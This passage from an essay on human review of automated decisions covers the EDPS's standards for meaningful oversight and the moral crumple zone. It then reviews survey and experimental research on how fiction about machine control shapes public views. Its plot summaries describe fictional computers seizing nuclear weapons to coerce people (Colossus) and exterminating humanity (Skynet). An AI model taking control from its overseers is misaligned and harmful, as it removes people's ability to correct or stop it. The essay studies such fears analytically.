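The EDPS suggests that when reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself. It also defines oversight as meaningful only if decisions improve as a result. This demanding standard is guidance on good practice, not legal interpretation. The clerk who reviewed 1,000 claims would fail it, because she got three fewer claims right than the software alone. She could still easily satisfy California's test, which depends on what the reviewer does, because she understands the scores,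 reads the files and can change the result.

### Who takes the blame

Even if review is often weak, the reviewer may be useful to her employer as someone to blame. Elish calls this danger the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish argues that a moral one protects the technology and leaves the blame with the person nearest the controls.

The EDPS describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was watching. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her a monotonous monitoring task of a kind that people are known to do badly. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

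Laws on human review could make it easier to blame individuals unfairly, because there is always a named reviewer. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by placing its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on individual reviewers. An employer could still discipline a clerk for missing an error, even if the workload it assigned made that likely. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the alerts, procedures and staffing before blaming the person on duty.

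### Reasons to keep the reviewer

One reply to Green is that people need somewhere to take a complaint. In an appeal, a policyholder can bring a new document or explain that the insurer has confused him with someone else, while a clerk doing routine review may see only the software's file. A right to human intervention can therefore be worth having even if routine review catches few errors. However, few people use it, as the American figures on denied health claims suggest.

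Dignity is another reason for human review. Someone who loses a benefit may feel entitled to have a person hear her side and give reasons she can challenge, even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes. This is a good argument for a hearing, but not for having an unseen official approve a thousand refusals a day, because he neither talks to the claimant nor explains the decision to her. The argument is also weaker where human decisions are much less accurate, since she may care more about getting her money than about who decides.

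A human decision-maker also gives the public someone to hold responsible. Elish's objection applies most directly here, because the reviewer may be responsible in name while a manager controls her software, targets and time. It would be fairer to hold the manager or the organisation responsible for how well review works, and the reviewer only for doing her part with reasonable care.

That requires a way to tell whether review works. Green proposes that agencies be required to justify their use of an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, subject to public scrutiny before adoption. The EDPS recommends regular outside audits and calls for standard measures of oversight performance. It reports that an audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the software's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases.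 A low override rate like this does not by itself show whether officers were exercising their own judgement.

Planting errors for reviewers to catch is more informative. The EDPS gives the example of airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. A regulator could require a bank or a benefits office to run similar tests, which would show whether reviewers catch errors without anyone having to prove what they were thinking.

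The test would not show why reviewers missed errors, but a regulator may be able to conclude that the safeguard is failing without knowing why. The test works best for mistakes with a clear answer, such as confusing two people or miscalculating an income. For a disputed shortlist of job applicants, the regulator would first have to decide which outputs were wrong.

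## How does fiction about machine control shape public views?

Laws on human review depend partly on what voters and politicians think can go wrong, and many people got their first idea of a machine making decisions from a film or story. The most famous of these stories are about machines that rebel. In others, people trust a machine that is wrong, which is much closer to what happened to the mammogram readers and the Greek teachers.

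### Machines that rebel and people who defer

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles and seals it off to prevent interference. Colossus links up with a similar Soviet computer, and the two use the missiles to force people to obey. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, the defence system Skynet becomes sentient and tries to wipe out humanity. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) calls Skynet's takeover a classic Pandora's box scenario, meaning a technology with catastrophic effects that people cannot control.

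Neither plot is mainly about over-reliance. The characters soon know that the machine is their enemy but cannot stop it, so more careful checking would not help them. Over-reliance appears only at the beginning of *Colossus*, when officials trust the computer's judgment over their own and give up the power to overrule it. Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar choice, with much lower stakes, when it let MiDAS issue fraud findings without a reviewer.

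In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and music. When the music and the bathwater deteriorate, they complain to a committee and then get used to the faults. Nobody understands the whole Machine, so nobody can repair it when it breaks down. The story shows over-reliance combined with lost skill rather than rebellion, and it anticipates Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators by more than 70 years. Forster's characters lose far more skill than the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have lost. They also show a form of complacency by ignoring faults they can plainly see.

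Other writers imagined errors that nobody corrects. Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) is a series of letters that begins when a man refuses to pay a book club that sent him the wrong book, Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped*. As his case passes from one computer to another, the unpaid bill becomes a charge of kidnapping and murdering Stevenson, who had died in 1894. A court sentences the man to death, and the governor's pardon is misrouted. In Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* (1985), an insect falls into a printer and changes the name Tuttle to Buttle on an official form. The authorities arrest the innocent Mr Buttle, who dies in custody, and then try to refund his widow because they overcharged him for his interrogation.

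The mistake in *Brazil* is to confuse two people, as the insurer's software does with two policyholders. Both stories show over-reliance, because officials accept a wrong output that a phone call could have exposed. But their institutions also have no workable way to admit a mistake, and in the Horizon and Robodebt scandals that failing did more of the damage than any individual's trust in a computer.

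In *WarGames* (1983), a person questions a computer's false warning before the military retaliates. A teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and screens at the American air-defence headquarters show Soviet missiles approaching. The computer's designer persuades the general in command to wait. Officers then stay on the phone to bases that the screens show as destroyed, and the people there answer. The general does what a good reviewer should by looking for evidence that did not come from the computer. The film came out nearly four months before Petrov judged a real missile warning to be false.

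An earlier scene in *WarGames* is just as relevant to human review. During a surprise test, a missile officer believes the launch order is real and refuses to carry it out. Officials treat such refusals as a defect and hand the launch controls to the computer. An organisation that counts every override as a staff failure could make the same mistake with ordinary software.

In *Mercy* (2026), directed by Timur Bekmambetov, a detective accused of murdering his wife has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge he once championed. No human judge reviews the verdict, so the film is closer to MiDAS than to a story about a judge who defers to software. As in Robodebt, the accused has to disprove the system's conclusion about him.

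### What comes to mind first

In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults, chosen to represent the population, what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". About 13 per cent described AI as dangerous or frightening, 11 per cent mentioned science fiction and 9 per cent called it a tool of progress. *The Terminator* or Skynet was the most common fictional example, with 35 mentions.

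Only 56 people, about 3 per cent of the sample, named a takeover or the end of the world as a danger, while 39 named surveillance and 38 named job losses. Accepting a machine's wrong answers was not among the five most common worries. Most respondents typed a word or a short phrase, so the answers show what came to mind most readily rather than everything that worried them.

### Does watching science fiction make people afraid of AI?

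Cultivation theory is one reason to expect fiction about machine control to shape public views. The communication researcher George Gerbner, who developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres. If most science fiction presents intelligent machines as a threat, its regular viewers should become more afraid of them than other people.

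Some surveys fit this prediction. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on the social effects of science fiction about AI and robots, describes two from the United States. In 2015, Liang and Lee surveyed 1,541 adults and found that those who watched more science fiction were moderately more likely to fear autonomous robots and AI. In 2013, Young and Carpenter surveyed 1,000 people about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Science-fiction fans were more opposed to these weapons, especially if they had been thinking about science fiction beforehand. Viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were also more likely to oppose them than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

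Young and Carpenter write in Good Authority, a political science website, that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" to attract public attention. An experiment in their study found no significant effect from how they framed the issue or from priming, which means bringing an idea to mind before asking a question. So the clearest link with science fiction came from people's own viewing habits, which the researchers did not manipulate.

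People can oppose autonomous weapons without fearing technology in general. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, argues that there are good reasons not to let machines decide whom to kill, and doubts that the concern comes mainly from films. She suspects that stories of robot uprisings have become politically prominent because people were already worried about the ethics of autonomous killing.

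Brewer and colleagues found no overall link between watching science fiction and support for AI. When they surveyed 1,205 of their original respondents again about six months later, viewing did not predict changes in support either. A link appeared only when the researchers also considered how often people followed technology news or talked about technology. The table gives the support their statistical model predicted in the second survey, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

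| Habit | People who rarely or never watch science fiction | Regular viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follow technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely or never talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talk about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Regular science fiction viewers who followed technology news were more favourable to AI than people who followed it but did not watch science fiction. Regular viewers who often talked about technology were much less favourable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made frightening plots seem exaggerated, while people focused on the more dramatic, menacing plots in conversation. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask what people had watched or what they said about it. The three combinations of habits that the researchers tested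 also explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support.

These surveys conflict less than they appear to, because their questions covered different things. The same person can support AI research, feel nervous about robots and want a ban on autonomous weapons. The surveys also grouped very different films together. If *The Terminator* makes some viewers more afraid and *Star Trek* makes others more hopeful, a question about science fiction in general may show no effect.

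None of the surveys can establish that films changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 70 out of 100 younger people watch science fiction, compared with 30 out of 100 older people, and that 60 per cent of the younger people and 40 per cent of the older ones support AI, whatever they watch. Of the 100 viewers, 54 would support AI, compared with 46 of the 100 non-viewers. This difference would arise because more of the viewers are young, even though the films had no effect.

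Researchers can adjust for age, but not for everything that leads a person to choose a film. Someone who already worries about machines may enjoy stories that take the worry seriously, and an enthusiast may watch the same stories for the gadgets. Brewer and colleagues accounted for each person's earlier opinion, so they came closer to isolating an effect than a single survey can, but something else could have changed fans' opinions between March and September 2020.

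### What happened when researchers chose the film

An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people watch. For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues recruited 56 adults, with an average age of 21, from introductory social science classes. They showed 29 of them *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film from the same year about a man who says he has built a time machine. The two groups found their films equally absorbing.

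Afterwards, the participants answered questions about robots that care for elderly people. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots could do, by one point on a five-point scale. In a second survey about 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points. But they were not significantly more willing to use a care robot, with a difference of 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 at the second survey. With so few participants, the true effect on willingness could be a small fall or a moderate rise.

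Appel and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect route. People with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that using them fitted their own principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use them. The estimated effect along this route was positive and significant. However, the experiment randomised only the film, so the links between clarity, fit with principles and willingness could have other causes. For example, someone who already liked the idea of care robots might have paid more attention to what the robot did.

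There is therefore firm evidence that one film gave students a lasting idea of an unfamiliar machine. It may not have made them like the machine more, and Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it. *Robot and Frank* is fairly gentle, so the experiment provides little evidence of how *The Terminator* affects its viewers.

Brewer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bingaman and three colleagues paired friendly or menacing pictures with short texts about AI. Support for AI was highest among people who saw friendly robots with a text about social progress. It was lowest among those who saw menacing pictures, such as Skynet, with a text about AI getting out of control. The result suggests that frightening pictures matter most when they accompany a matching argument. But looking at a few pictures is very different from watching a film,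 and people answered soon after seeing them.

A story's setting may also affect how much people apply it to real life. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by Rapp and others in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world. They did so less when the story was set in a fantastic world than in an ordinary one. Viewers may therefore learn more about computer errors from a drama set in a village post office than from one about a war against robots.

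### Vivid disasters and vague hopes

Fiction can also influence what people can imagine, even if it does not change what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, who were not studying science or technology. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. The students first imagined a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely each was. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they actually expected.

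More than half of the students said a negative future was easier to talk about than a positive one. Students described bad futures with uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do, and about a third of them used a film title such as *The Matrix* as shorthand. One thought of *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything for people who sit around all day, an idea close to Forster's. Descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, such as better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes.

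Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction unprompted. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it anyway. Some knew the plots only from jokes or conversation. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. This is a problem for surveys of viewing habits, because a person who never watches science fiction may still have picked up its best-known ideas.

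Few students took the films as forecasts. Most thought science fiction exaggerated the problem but had some truth in it, while six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Students tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI.

Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the detailed bad futures and the thin good ones an "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to the lack of hopeful stories. That explanation is reasonable but hard to test with these interviews. Disasters may be easier to describe on any subject because they involve more events than life in a contented society. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have asked the same students about the future of a subject with few famous films, such as farming. The interviewers also asked about a time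 50 to 100 years ahead, which probably encouraged students to think of science fiction.

Students in the later interviews relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and whether AI decisions are fair. This suggests that people who use a real system can come to draw on fiction less for their ideas about AI. However, the two groups were different people, and news coverage of AI had changed in between.

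### Do stories of rebellion distract people?

Isabella Hermann argues that stories about conscious machines draw attention away from surveillance, biased systems and the exploitation of workers. Bory and colleagues distinguish "strong AI" stories, about superintelligence and wars with machines, from "weak AI" stories, about systems that already exist. They worry that the popularity of strong AI stories leaves less attention and money for the problems of existing systems. Over-reliance on automated decisions is one of these problems, since a wrong fraud score can harm a policyholder even if the system has no will of its own.

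Jenny Kitzinger and Emma Hughes ran 20 focus groups in Britain, with 45 follow-up interviews, about technologies such as genetically modified crops and stem-cell research. People often mentioned science fiction, but ironically or critically, and they used it to illustrate a point, not as a source of facts. Kitzinger argues that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for the public's fears lets them avoid answering the concerns themselves.

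Her point is good, and the Hungarian students also treated films critically. But it does not fully answer Hermann, because a person can disbelieve a film and still think of its plot first. A clerk who finds Skynet ridiculous might conclude that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, and so see no danger in her fraud score. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like a film.

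A survey of 1,222 Americans in 2020 offers some support for the idea of distraction. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked people what AI can do and whether entertainment represents it realistically. Of those who thought the portrayal realistic, 54 per cent said that AI can replace human jobs, compared with 69 per cent of those who thought it unrealistic. For surveillance, the figures were 45 and 59 per cent. The first group was slightly more likely to say that AI can take over the world (24 per cent compared with 19), but the difference between these two groups alone could be due to chance.

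Optimism could also explain these figures. People who found on-screen AI realistic were more optimistic about AI in general, so they may have worried less about their jobs. Respondents who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover. They were more likely to say that AI can replace jobs and carry out surveillance, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

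The distraction argument also rests on the assumption that attention is limited, so worrying about one danger leaves less concern for another. None of these surveys tested that assumption. A film about a rebellious computer might instead interest people in AI, and some of them might then read about benefits software. The argument also depends on the premise that losing control of AI is a distant danger, which many AI researchers dispute.

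### Two dramas and two changes in policy

Fiction could matter even if it leaves most people's opinions unchanged, provided it reaches someone with power. Carpenter observes in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. Two well-known episodes involve stories about computer error.

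Fred Kaplan recounts in his book *Dark Territory* (2016) that President Ronald Reagan watched the film *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983 and, a few days later, asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether someone could really break into the military's computers. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a national security directive on protecting government computers and communications.

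If Kaplan's account is right, the film prompted the president's question. It is less certain that the film caused the directive. Computer scientists had warned the government about break-ins since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. Officials who already wanted a stronger policy may have used the president's interest to get one sooner. Other events could also have played a part in the fifteen months between the film and the directive.

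The directive also addressed only one of the film's two dangers. It covered intruders and other threats to information security, but not the risk that a general would believe a false warning. Viewers can watch people nearly start a war because they trust a screen, and still come away worried about hackers. If *WarGames* did change policy, the change did little to address over-reliance.

In the first week of January 2024, the British channel ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about postmasters whom the Post Office had blamed for Horizon's false shortfalls. On 10 January, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to quash convictions based on Horizon. It took effect in May in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law.

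The timing strongly suggests that the drama mattered. The main facts had been public for years. The High Court had ruled for the postmasters in 2019, the Court of Appeal had quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and a public inquiry was under way. The difference in January 2024 was that millions of people had just watched the story and were angry about it. Without the drama, courts would probably have kept quashing convictions case by case, and some postmasters would have waited much longer.

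The drama could have this effect only because postmasters had already sued, journalists had investigated and judges had examined the evidence about Horizon. A court had found the system unreliable, so viewers did not have to decide that for themselves. A similar drama in 2005 would have had much less evidence behind it, and the Post Office would have denied its claims.

The 2024 law helped people whom courts had already convicted, but it left in place the English courts' presumption that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. As with *WarGames*, politicians responded to the most visible wrong in the story. The habit of trusting the machine's figures was harder to legislate against, and perhaps less obvious to viewers watching a Post Office that would not admit its mistakes.

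### Fiction and over-reliance itself

Pintér's review describes no study as measuring whether fiction changes people's views of over-reliance or how carefully they check a machine's output. The studies it covers deal with fear, support for AI or what people associate with robots. The interviews by Vicsek and Pinter do not measure these effects either, and the film experiment by Appel and colleagues asked only about care robots. Pintér adds that there are few experiments on how science fiction affects attitudes and no studies that follow people over a long period.

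Fiction about machine control could plausibly either increase or reduce over-reliance on automated decisions. After watching *The Terminator*, a clerk might distrust all software and reject correct fraud scores along with wrong ones, which would be under-reliance. She might equally decide that her own software needs no checking because it isn't hostile like the machines in the film. After *Brazil*, in which a misprinted name leads to the wrong man's arrest, she might check a policyholder's name more carefully.

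Researchers could test this with methods they already use to study automation bias. They could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator*, *Brazil* or an unrelated film, then ask them to review automated recommendations on insurance claims, some of them deliberately wrong, on the same day and again two weeks later. They would need to count how many correct recommendations people rejected as well as how many wrong ones, because a film that merely made people suspicious would increase both. If each person judged a single wrong recommendation, the researchers would need nearly 400 people per film for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60 to 50 per cent. Appel and colleagues had about a seventh of that number in their whole experiment.

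Fiction is unlikely to have a large effect on how much people rely on automated advice. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who had just read a warning that AI makes mistakes still followed much of its wrong advice, and a film would be a less direct warning because it would not be about the software they were about to use. But a story is more memorable than a line of text, and the students who watched *Robot and Frank* still had a clearer idea of care robots two weeks later.
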